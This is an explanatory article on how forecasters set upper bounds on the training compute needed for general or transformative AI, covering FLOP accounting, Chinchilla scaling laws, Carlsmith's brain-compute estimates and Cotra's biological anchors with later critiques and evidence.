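# Upper bounds on the compute needed for general AI: methods, reference classes and the question of scaling limits

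## What an upper bound on compute is

An upper bound on the compute needed for general AI is an amount of computation that would be enough, if certain premises hold, to train a machine to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. "Compute" means computation treated as a resource that developers buy by the unit. Forecasters estimate the bound from the human brain, biological evolution, and the way neural networks improve as they grow. Their estimates vary widely, and AI companies passed some of them years ago. The estimate from evolution is about 10^41 operations, hundreds of trillions of times as many as in the largest known training run.

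Forecasters base their estimates on compute partly because it is easy to count, while data and algorithms have no standard unit. Another reason is historical. Many researchers hoped to find the right theory of intelligence, but impressive results repeatedly came only once computing was cheap enough for simple methods to work, according to *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023), an essay from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. The essay presents this history as an initial case for focusing on compute and adds that better algorithms have mattered about as much in several fields.

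### Counting operations

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on real numbers. FLOP counts the total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 1e23 means a 1 followed by 23 zeros. They compare totals in orders of magnitude (OOMs), each a factor of ten. A run of 1e26 FLOP is three OOMs, or a thousand times, larger than one of 1e23, and doubling a run adds about 0.3 of an OOM.

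A neural network's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. Training also involves working out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations, for a total of roughly six per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.1e23 operations (FLOP), the figure in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. The calculation leaves out attention, the step that relates tokens to one another, because it typically accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

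Running GPT-3 takes about 3.5e11 FLOP per token, so training it took as much compute as running it for about 900 billion tokens. Researchers still use the same rule, though *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts only active parameters, since some newer designs use just part of the network for each token. Reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own answers, takes at least eight operations per parameter per token, two to generate the token and six to train on it.

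Epoch AI estimates that training took 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 3.8e25 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. The largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5e26 FLOP. It estimates that the run took about 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite regulatory thresholds of 1e25 FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and 1e26 in the United States' AI Diffusion Framework. Newer models do not always use more compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP, according to a company disclosure covered by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

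These figures vary in quality. For Llama, Epoch AI could multiply parameters by tokens. For some other models, it estimated compute from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models of known size. Epoch AI also notes that "training compute" normally means only the final run, not the experiments before it.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error as a function of its size, data or compute. The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 language models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

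L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero, and a loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

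E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large N and D become because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the loss added by the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart, fitted the formula again and got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2085 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann's group confirmed that the error arose because their fitting program had stopped too early. With the new constants, ten times as many parameters cut the model-size penalty to a little under half. The constants are still rough, and the standard error on B is more than half of B.

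Hoffmann and colleagues studied how to split a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more data, and concluded that both should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks, although the refitted formula gives them similar losses, 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. Small differences in loss can therefore matter in use.

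Any bound that starts from such a formula has two limitations. First, when *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small runs and used it to predict larger ones, the predictions got worse as the gap in compute widened. Second, a model's loss does not fully determine its capability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) credits falling loss with most of the gains from GPT-3.5 onwards, but points out that step-by-step reasoning greatly improves what a model can do without lowering its loss. A forecaster therefore needs a further premise to infer a capability from a loss.

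### The requirement, and what it is for

The compute requirement is the least training compute that would produce a system of a stated capability with the methods available at a stated date. M(t) is the set of methods developers could use at date t, and C(m) is the training compute that method m needs to reach the target. The requirement R(t) is the smallest C(m) among the methods in M(t). Developers add methods and rarely lose any, so R(t) can fall over time but should not rise. If any one method in M(t) can reach the target, its C(m) is an upper bound on R(t).

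For example, Gopher used about 5e23 FLOP to reach a loss of 2.00. According to the refitted formula, a developer could reach the same loss with about half that compute, 2.5e23 FLOP, just by splitting the budget optimally between model size and training data.

A compute requirement therefore needs a date. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated "2020 training computation requirements", meaning the compute needed with that year's architectures and algorithms. It accounted for later improvements in a separate step. A requirement also depends on how much compute the finished system may use when it runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varies how much compute AI agents can use on a task before stopping, and its *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that raising this limit changes the capability that evaluators measure.

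An upper bound also depends on the target, which may be general capability or transformative AI. A system has general capability if it can do nearly all the intellectual tasks that people do, though it's debatable whether to compare it with the median person, the top tenth or everyone. Transformative AI is defined instead by its effects. Cotra defines it as a model whose many running copies would change the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, means systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Epoch AI's essay uses measurable milestones, including a year in which gross world product exceeds 130% of its previous peak.

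A bound on the training compute for one target is not automatically a bound for the other, because either could be reached without the other. A collection of narrow programs might transform the economy even though none of them is general. In its essay, Epoch AI imagines that software as efficient as a human brain had suddenly appeared in 2023. At 1e15 FLOP/s per brain, all the AI chips then in the world could have run about 10 million human-equivalent workers, compared with a human labour force of around 3 billion. Such software would have been general but, for a while, not transformative.

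### Bounds, estimates and ceilings

Suppose a kitchen pipe leaks and you want to know the least you must pay for a lasting repair. A plumber's signed offer to do it for $400 is a hard upper bound, because you cannot need to pay more if the plumber honours the offer. If you know only that a neighbour paid $400 for a similar job, you have a soft upper bound, because your repair will probably cost no more but could if your leak is worse. Your median estimate, the figure you think the true cost is equally likely to be above or below, might be $250. The replacement part alone costs $60, which is a lower bound.

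Readers of AI forecasts often mistake an upper bound for a best guess, and the two can differ greatly. Epoch AI's essay gives a soft upper bound of about 1e35 FLOP, with 2022 algorithms, for matching people at tasks longer than a scientific paper. The same author's central guess for transformative AI is 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. The targets differ a little, but reading the first number as a best guess would overstate the compute the author expects to be needed by a factor of a thousand.

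Whether a bound is hard or soft depends on its premises. *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a short restatement of Cotra's argument, assumes that compute will be the main bottleneck and that AI labs will not be much less efficient than nature at turning compute into intelligence. If both premises hold, labs will be able to build human-level AI once they have about as much compute as nature used to produce human brains, "or earlier". This is an upper bound because labs may turn out to be far more efficient than nature. The bound is soft for someone who is only 80% sure of the premises, because the argument then supports only 80% confidence in the conclusion.

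All of these figures concern how much compute general AI would need. A performance ceiling is a different kind of claim, namely that a method would never reach general AI, however much compute it used.

The scaling law shows both. Suppose a developer wants a loss of 1.93 and will only make the model bigger, keeping the training data at Gopher's 300 billion tokens. The data penalty then stays at 0.13, and adding it to E gives 1.95. Even an infinitely large model could not get below that, so this method hits a ceiling before reaching the target. A developer who increases model and data together reaches 1.93 at about 4e24 FLOP, if the formula holds that far. That figure is an upper bound on the compute needed to reach the target, and the first method's ceiling does not weaken it. A critic can defeat a particular bound by showing that the method behind it stalls short of the target, but showing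 that no amount of compute would suffice requires finding a ceiling on every available method.

### What a soft bound does to a forecast

An upper bound can raise the probability that the requirement is far below the bound. Suppose a forecaster knows almost nothing about the requirement and spreads probability evenly over each factor of ten from 1e26 to 1e50 FLOP. Four of these 24 steps are below 1e30, so the chance of a requirement that low is 17%. The forecaster then learns that the requirement has a 90% chance of being below 1e41. This raises the total probability of the 15 steps below 1e41 from 62.5% to 90%, or 6% each, so the chance of a requirement below 1e30 rises to 24%. If the bound is 1e35 instead, the 90% is spread over nine steps and the chance rises to 40%.

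For any figure x under the bound, the new probability that the requirement is below x equals 0.9 times the old one, divided by the old probability of being below the bound. The rule assumes that the bound brings no news about how to divide belief beneath it. The answer therefore depends on where the forecaster started:

| Starting belief | Chance below 1e30 at first | After 90% below 1e41 | After 90% below 1e35 |
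|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 1e26 to 1e50 | 17% | 24% | 40% |
| Even, 1e26 to 1e60 | 12% | 24% | 40% |
| Even, 1e28 to 1e50 | 9% | 14% | 26% |
| Bell curve around 1e32, standard deviation 3 OOMs | 25% | 25% | 27% |

Once the bound is in place, extending the range upward makes no difference, but moving the bottom of the range by two orders of magnitude cuts the final figure from 40% to 26%. The bell curve has the centre and spread that Epoch AI's author gave in 2023. Someone who starts with that curve already puts more than 99% probability below 1e41 and 84% below 1e35, so the 1e41 bound adds almost nothing and the tighter 1e35 bound adds little. Two people can therefore accept the same soft bound and rightly change their minds by very different amounts.

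To turn a requirement into a date, a forecaster takes the gap in OOMs between it and the largest current training run, then divides by the yearly growth in OOMs of effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. For example, a requirement of 1e30 FLOP is 3.3 OOMs above Grok 4. Physical compute grows by 0.7 OOMs a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that continues and better algorithms add 0.3 OOMs a year, training runs would reach the requirement in a little over three years. The 0.3 is illustrative; Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the speed of algorithmic progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

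## The human brain as a reference: operations per second and over a lifetime

Human brains acquire general capability by learning, which makes them an obvious place to look for an upper bound. A forecaster who knew how many operations per second a computer needs to do a brain's work could multiply that rate by the number of seconds in a childhood to estimate the compute needed for learning. But neurons exchange electrical and chemical signals and don't perform floating-point operations, so nobody can measure the rate directly from a brain.

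In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer, given the right software, to do any cognitive task the brain can do. He compares this to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge you can study is steel. You could work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, which gives an upper bound, but it makes little sense to ask for the one number of bricks "equivalent" to the steel bridge.

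The estimate covers only the compute needed to run a finished mind, not to train one. It also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy.

### Scaling up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, made an early estimate in 1988 from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. About a million nerve fibres carry its results to the rest of the brain. Moravec assumed that each fibre reports edges and motion in one small patch of the scene. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations. People stop seeing separate images at around ten per second, so he budgeted ten detections per fibre per second:

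1,000,000 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 1e9 calculations per second

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina. Moravec rounded this ratio to 100,000 and multiplied it by his estimate for the retina to get 1e14 calculations per second for the whole brain. He was still defending the method in 1998, when he asked how far computers were from approximating the human intellect and argued that computer power determined the pace of AI progress.

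Both steps are open to challenge. The retina does more than detect edges and motion. For example, it anticipates where a moving object will be and adapts to different light levels. Carlsmith estimated that two neural networks trained to predict the signals retinal cells send to the brain need 1e7 and 1e8 FLOP/s per cell, compared with the 1,000 Moravec allowed. However, predicting the exact signals may be much harder than doing the retina's job. Some image classifiers, which recognise whole objects, use about as much compute as one of these networks needs for 2,500 retinal cells.

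The scaling factor is just as uncertain. The brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses, the junctions between neurons. Moravec preferred to scale by mass and volume because the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed. Anders Sandberg, who has written on brain emulation, objected that the tissues differ too much and preferred to count neurons. Across these choices, estimates for the whole brain run from 1e12 to 1e20. The retina is also less plastic than the rest of the brain, and signals in it flow mostly one way.

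Carlsmith calls this general approach the functional method. It can start from any part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, and he also applied it to the visual cortex. An image classifier with roughly human accuracy on a standard test used about 1e9 FLOP per image, or 1e10 FLOP/s at ten images per second. If the whole brain needs 1e15 FLOP/s, that kind of classification would take a hundred-thousandth of its compute. Whether that fraction is reasonable is hard to judge, because the visual cortex does much more than classify images. In one study of 307 neurons in a monkey's primary visual cortex, the image explained more than 15% of the variation in firing for only about half of them. Carlsmith treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that his main estimate, which comes from counting synapses, isn't much too low.

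### Counting synapses and spikes

When a neuron fires, it sends an electrical spike to its synapses with other neurons. At each synapse, the spike can raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the connection. The receiving neuron fires too if its voltage gets high enough. Carlsmith's mechanistic method adds up the compute needed to model these events in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do.

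The human brain has around 1e11 neurons and between 1e14 and 1e15 synapses. Its energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. Peter Lennie, a neuroscientist, calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and put the average in the cortex at 0.16 spikes per second. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1. Many older estimates assumed an average of 10 or even 100, which would take more energy than the brain has.

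The simplest model of a spike arriving at a synapse is a single addition, in which the computer adds the connection's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. That is one FLOP. At the high end, Carlsmith allows 100. This covers a 2010 estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who budgeted 40 FLOP for the way a synapse's effect changes over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves some room for other complications. So:

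(1e14 to 1e15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP per spike) = 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a typical simulation updates every neuron hundreds or thousands of times per second, while a synapse needs computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once every few seconds. A very simple rule applied every 10 milliseconds takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that produce a spike, takes about a million. Multiplying by 1e11 neurons again gives 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s.

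Carlsmith guesses that learning, which changes the strength of synapses, also needs no more than 100 FLOP per spike, partly because training artificial networks in the standard way takes only a small multiple of the compute needed to run them. He adds no compute for the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread through whole regions, because most are slower or less precise. Glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each non-neuronal cell uses only 3% as much energy as a neuron. The overall range therefore stays at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, with 1e15 in the middle.

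### Disputes over what to count

The figure depends heavily on the decision to count spikes. Updating every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, would take 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

A single neuron may also do more than these models allow, because its dendrites, the branching fibres that receive signals, can combine those signals in complicated ways. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and takes about 2e10 FLOP/s to run, which would come to 2e21 FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons. A much smaller network was enough when they removed one type of receptor from the simulated neuron, so most of the difficulty seems to come from that receptor.

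Carlsmith doesn't treat this as strong evidence. Beniaguev's group thought a smaller network could probably do the same job, and predicting a system can take a lot of computation even if the system itself can't compute much. For example, forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does.

In 2008, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the compute needed to emulate a brain at different levels of detail. Their estimates ranged from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of groups of neurons to 1e43 FLOP/s for one that follows single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, most participants seemed to favour a level of detail that would take between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s.

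Counting parts can also give a figure that is much too high. Suppose someone who didn't understand computers applied the mechanistic method to Nvidia's V100 chip, allowing one FLOP per transistor per clock tick. With 2e10 transistors and about 1e9 ticks per second, they would get 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip actually performs about 1e14, so their estimate would be 200,000 times too high. The method may overestimate the brain's compute in a similar way. Recordings suggest that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies in only about ten independent ways, so a program might be able to replace the network with a few variables.

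Nobody has settled the matter by building a working model, even of a very simple animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. He found that experts' answers depended a lot on where they put the burden of proof. Some start with a simple model and want evidence that it leaves out something important, while others start with the full biology and want evidence that a simplification is safe.

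### The energy limit and the communication estimate

Any estimate made by counting the brain's parts could be too low if neuroscientists have missed a part that matters. The brain's energy supply sets a limit that doesn't depend on counting parts. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3e-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. Sandberg published a similar limit of 1.6e22 in 2016, using a smaller figure for the energy per bit.

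Only the energy-based method is meant to give an upper bound on the brain's computation, because the same 20 watts must power everything in the brain, including dendrites, glial cells and any molecular machinery not yet discovered. In the other methods, a researcher chooses a level of detail that seems sufficient, and a new discovery could raise the estimate.

The true requirement could still exceed the cap. The cap limits bits erased, and converting it to a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer never needs more than one FLOP to reproduce the effect of erasing one bit. Landauer's principle also sets no minimum energy for reversible operations, which erase nothing. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the true requirement is unlikely to be above the cap, and it is probably far below. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the theoretical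 minimum energy. If that holds for the whole brain, 20 watts supports something like 1e14 to 1e17 bits per second, close to the range estimated by counting synapses.

Carlsmith's last method estimates the brain's computing power from the communication between its neurons. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated how many signals per second pass between neurons, using a measure that computer scientists also apply to supercomputers. The few machines it compared handled roughly two billion signals per second for each trillion FLOP/s. If the same ratio holds for brains, they perform the equivalent of about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith included this method mainly to encourage further work and had not checked the figures.

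| Method | Whole-brain figure (FLOP/s) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 1e13 to 1e17 | Modelling spikes, firing and simple learning captures nearly everything that matters |
| Function, from the retina | 1e12 to 1e20 | The rest of the brain costs as much per gram, neuron or synapse as the retina |
| Physical limit | At most about 1e22 | A computer needs no more than one FLOP per bit the brain erases |
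| Communication | 1e16 to 3e17 | Brains and computers have the same ratio of communication to computation |

Carlsmith concluded that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain, and gave a probability of under 10% that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is needed. He consulted more than 30 experts, but warned that the way he found them may have favoured people who expect low requirements.

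In 2020, a V100 chip cost about $10,000 and delivered 1e14 FLOP/s, while Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, cost about $1 billion and delivered 4e17 FLOP/s. If Carlsmith's middle figure is right, machines fast enough to run a mind already existed, though training one would take far more compute.

### The lifetime anchor

Cotra treated the time from infancy to peak productivity as the brain's training, and put it at 1e9 seconds, or about 32 years. At 1e15 FLOP/s, her figure for the brain's speed, this training takes 1e24 FLOP, which she calls the lifetime anchor. That is only ten times the compute DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its 2019 program for playing the video game StarCraft II. With Carlsmith's full range for the brain's speed, the anchor could be anywhere from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

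Cotra did not think researchers in 2020 could match a child's efficiency, so she centred her estimate about three orders of magnitude higher, at 1e27. She called the size of the adjustment somewhat arbitrary, but gave several reasons for making one.

AI models need far more data than people do. A person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of experience, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, trained on about 200. None of these systems was close to transformative.

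Cotra also argues that a model less efficient than the brain needs both more compute per second and more training data. A model that needs ten times as much compute per second as a brain will probably have about ten times as many parameters too. More parameters need more data, so the total training compute goes up about a hundredfold.

Another reason comes from comparing human technology with nature. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, had briefly compared artefacts with their biological counterparts. The artefacts tended to take 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thinks that a brain's operations per second are more like the energy needed to run an artefact, and the computation of a whole childhood is more like the energy needed to make one.

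Finally, evolution may have given babies a head start with faces, grammar, the edges of objects and basic physics. A developer would have to build this knowledge into the model, which could take trial and error, or use extra compute to let the model learn it.

Even after the adjustment, Cotra doubted that the anchor was a good guide. The lifetime figure could be right only if one of two things were true, and she thought both unlikely. Either a model that needed thousands of times less compute to run than a brain would be enough, and could learn from feedback every few seconds, or a brain-sized model could learn from much less data than existing trends implied.

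Cotra's other main objection is based on market efficiency. Her distribution around 1e27 FLOP was so wide that it gave a substantial chance that a training run no bigger than AlphaStar's would have been enough. That run cost about $1 million. Many companies could have spent $30 million or even $1 billion on a system that would transform the economy, but none had produced one. Cotra therefore set the probability of a requirement below 1e23 FLOP to roughly zero and reduced the probability between 1e23 and 1e27, with smaller reductions towards the top of that range. These changes removed about 30% of the anchor's probability and raised the median to about 1e28 FLOP.

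The argument is strongest for amounts of compute that companies had already tried. For larger amounts, it depends on what companies knew, because a company won't pay for a $1 billion training run without reason to think it would work. The lack of such runs in 2020 is therefore better evidence of companies' expectations than of what the runs would have achieved. Companies have since trained models with hundreds of times the original 1e24 FLOP.

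### Byrnes's defence

The strongest case for the lifetime anchor concerns a kind of AI that nobody has built. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Steven Byrnes (2021) supposes that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm very different from those of deep neural networks. He also supposes that people could understand this algorithm and will eventually work it out, though nobody has yet. Byrnes doesn't fully believe these assumptions but is interested in what follows from them.

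If they are true, most of Cotra's objections are no longer persuasive. The amount of data GPT-3 needed can't be used to estimate how much an algorithm that works like the brain's would need, because such an algorithm should learn from about as little data as a brain does. The market argument fails too, since companies can't use an algorithm that doesn't exist yet.

Byrnes also argues that the comparison with nature counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith's figure is in FLOP/s, so it already includes the inefficiency of doing a brain's work on silicon chips. At one rough estimate of chip efficiency, 1e15 FLOP/s would take 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much power as a brain uses. It would be a mistake to multiply this by another 1,000 on the grounds that human technology is generally less efficient than nature.

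Byrnes expects the adjustment to go the other way. Simulating the brain's neurons would take 1e24 FLOP by definition, but a programmer who understood what the neurons were doing could skip most of the computation. For example, some circuits of around 30 neurons only send a wave of activity round and round. A computer could simulate every neuron and connection in such a circuit, or run one line of code that calculates a sine wave. Given the assumptions, Byrnes thinks there is at least a 25% chance that training would cost less than $10 million.

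The double-counting objection works only if engineers know the algorithm. Cotra's factor of 1,000 mostly reflects how much worse the learning methods of 2020 were than a child's, and that gap remains however carefully one converts neurons into FLOP. Cotra was estimating the compute required with 2020 methods, while Byrnes describes what the requirement might fall to after a discovery that could take five years or fifty, or never happen.

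Byrnes also doesn't address one of Cotra's reasons. A baby's brain comes with whatever evolution built into it, and the 1e24 FLOP doesn't include the compute needed to find that design. Engineers who knew the learning algorithm might still have to discover the right starting point, and it is hard to say how much compute that would take.

### What a brain figure can bound

If the human brain performs about 1e15 FLOP/s, a person goes from a newborn's abilities to an educated adult's general capability on roughly 1e24 FLOP. That figure is an upper bound on the compute needed by anyone who can copy both the newborn's brain and the way it learns. Nobody can do this, so the requirement with today's methods could be far higher.

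To bound the compute engineers would need, a forecaster must multiply 1e24 FLOP by the ratio of their best method's compute to the brain's. Cotra's adjustment sets this ratio at 1,000, while Byrnes expects it to fall well below 1 once people understand the brain's algorithm. With a ratio of 1,000 and Carlsmith's full range for the brain's speed, the bound could be anywhere from 1e25 to 1e29 FLOP. Neuroscientists can narrow the range for the brain's speed but can't determine the ratio, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubts that comparing the resources used by such different processes can determine it either. Cotra avoids the problem in her preferred estimates by using the brain only to guess how large a model must be, then working out the compute needed for training from the behaviour of artificial neural networks.

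## From brain size to training cost: the neural network and genome estimates

The three estimates that Cotra relied on most start from a neural network about the size of a human brain. She worked out the compute needed to train it with one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much as a person could in one second. Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's report quotes the example of a language model, for which a subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words of text. A model that reads a thousand times faster than a person goes through a thousand subjective seconds in each real second.

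P is the number of parameters. The model needs K·P^α data points, each of which is one useful piece of feedback. The exponent α sets how fast this number grows with P, and K is a constant multiplier. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds the model must run to get one data point.

### The size of the model

Cotra set F at 1e16, ten times her figure for the brain. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained the need for an adjustment in a comment on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released the report. A forecaster who copied the brain's figure in 1980 would have got the same answer as one in 2020, as if algorithms hadn't improved in 40 years.

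To judge the methods of 2020, Cotra compared some models with animals whose brains use a similar amount of compute. AlphaStar uses about as much compute as a bee's brain, and she thought it reasonable to call the two about equally sophisticated. GPT-3 uses somewhat more and seemed to her more sophisticated than a bee. She also guessed that an AI system could use a tenth of the compute by doing without skills that people needed only in their ancestral environment. Christiano's comparison of artefacts with nature suggested that AI would need more compute, not less. Her final factor of ten was an intuitive guess, and she left a margin of several orders of magnitude around it.

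Cotra derived the number of parameters from F. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter in each pass over an input. She expected 0.1 to 10 passes per second to be enough, partly because people speak at about 2.5 words per second and take about a quarter of a second to react. Each parameter then accounts for 0.1 to 1,000 operations per second, and dividing F by this range gives 1e13 to 1e17 parameters. Her central figure was 3e14, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 has and slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

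### The amount of training data

Many theoretical results imply that data should grow in proportion to parameters, which would make α equal to 1. Of the experiments available in 2020, one set on language models gave 0.37 or 0.74, depending on the measure, and another on several kinds of task gave 1.39. Cotra put more weight on the language model experiments because they measured the data needed to reach a target accuracy, which was closer to her question. She chose 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many data points.

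She tried the formula on a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Learning a game well takes a person hours, so she set H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. She guessed that the model would have to be bigger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 3e9 parameters and 1e11 operations per subjective second. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8:

data points = 1,700 × (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e10

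training FLOP = 1e11 × 3,600 × 6.5e10 ≈ 2e25

Cotra put the cost at $200 million, which would explain why nobody had done it by 2020. (Her draft has 1e11 in place of P at this step, but her total fits 3e9.)

For the brain-sized model, the same constants give 6.5e14 data points, or about two per parameter. Multiplying by F gives 6.5e30 FLOP for each second of H.

### Effective horizon length

Training repeatedly makes small changes to a model and keeps the ones that help. Cotra, quoted in AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, defined effective horizon length as how much data a model must process, on average, to show whether a small change has made it better or worse. She called it her biggest source of uncertainty.

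A developer who wants a model to answer customer service calls could train it on ordinary text, then on transcripts of calls, and then on people's ratings of its answers. A call lasts a few minutes, so H is a few minutes at most. H is probably much shorter, because much of the training teaches the model to produce sensible English, with feedback on every word, and because the right reply tends to depend on what the customer has just said.

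Now suppose the developer wants a model that can prove difficult theorems, and lets it work on each theorem for three subjective years before telling it whether the proof succeeded. Each attempt yields one data point, and the same running time would cover about 500,000 three-minute calls.

Cotra thought transformative AI might need something like the second kind of training. To replace workers across the economy or do original science, a model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. Standard training methods are far less efficient, and she doubted researchers could design a good enough method by hand. They might instead use meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a model with its own, better way of learning. Evolution seems to have produced human learning this way, and each of its trials lasted a generation, which for most of our ancestors meant months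 or years.

She therefore made three estimates, which differ only in H:

| Estimate | Range of H | Middle of range | Formula with K = 1,700 (FLOP) | Cotra's median (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 2e32 | 1e31 |
| Medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 2e35 | 3e34 |
| Long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 2e38 | 1e38 |

The last two columns differ, by a factor of 20 for the short horizon. Cotra took her medians from wide probability distributions, whereas the formula column multiplies single figures. The amount of data is also uncertain. Shah gives 1e13 data points for the brain-sized model, 65 times fewer than K = 1,700 implies. Cotra warned when she released the draft that she hadn't settled many of the inputs. Even so, an error of this size is small compared with the millionfold difference between the short and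 long horizons.

A real training run would mix horizons, and a few long tasks can account for most of the compute. If 99% of data points took one second and 1% took a year, the average would be nearly four days. Cotra also tried a model in which a share q of the data has a horizon of one second, the same share of the remainder has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes when q is 80% and 4.4 years when q is 20%.

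She saw several ways to keep H short. People can reward behaviour they expect to bring benefits later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing her teeth. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain the steps together. Some long-range skills may also be simple enough to learn from few examples. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI Five, with a horizon of about two minutes, beat strong players, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

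### Later evidence on data and horizons

Hoffmann's group found in 2022 that data should grow in proportion to parameters, so α should be about 1. In a comment on nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a post about that result, Jacob Hilton calculated the effect on Cotra's estimates. He found that if transformative models are 100,000 times larger than the models of the time, they will take ten times as much compute as she estimated. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives a similar answer, since a brain-sized model would need 6e15 data points, nine times as many as Cotra's constants imply.

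*The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* also tested the formula on reinforcement learning, using video games and a toy task with an adjustable horizon. The compute required still followed a power law in model size, with a similar exponent, and the multiplier varied a lot between environments. Both results support the form of Cotra's formula, but longer horizons added less compute than multiplying by H would suggest. The experiments left out the scarcity of rewards in many long tasks, which could increase the compute required.

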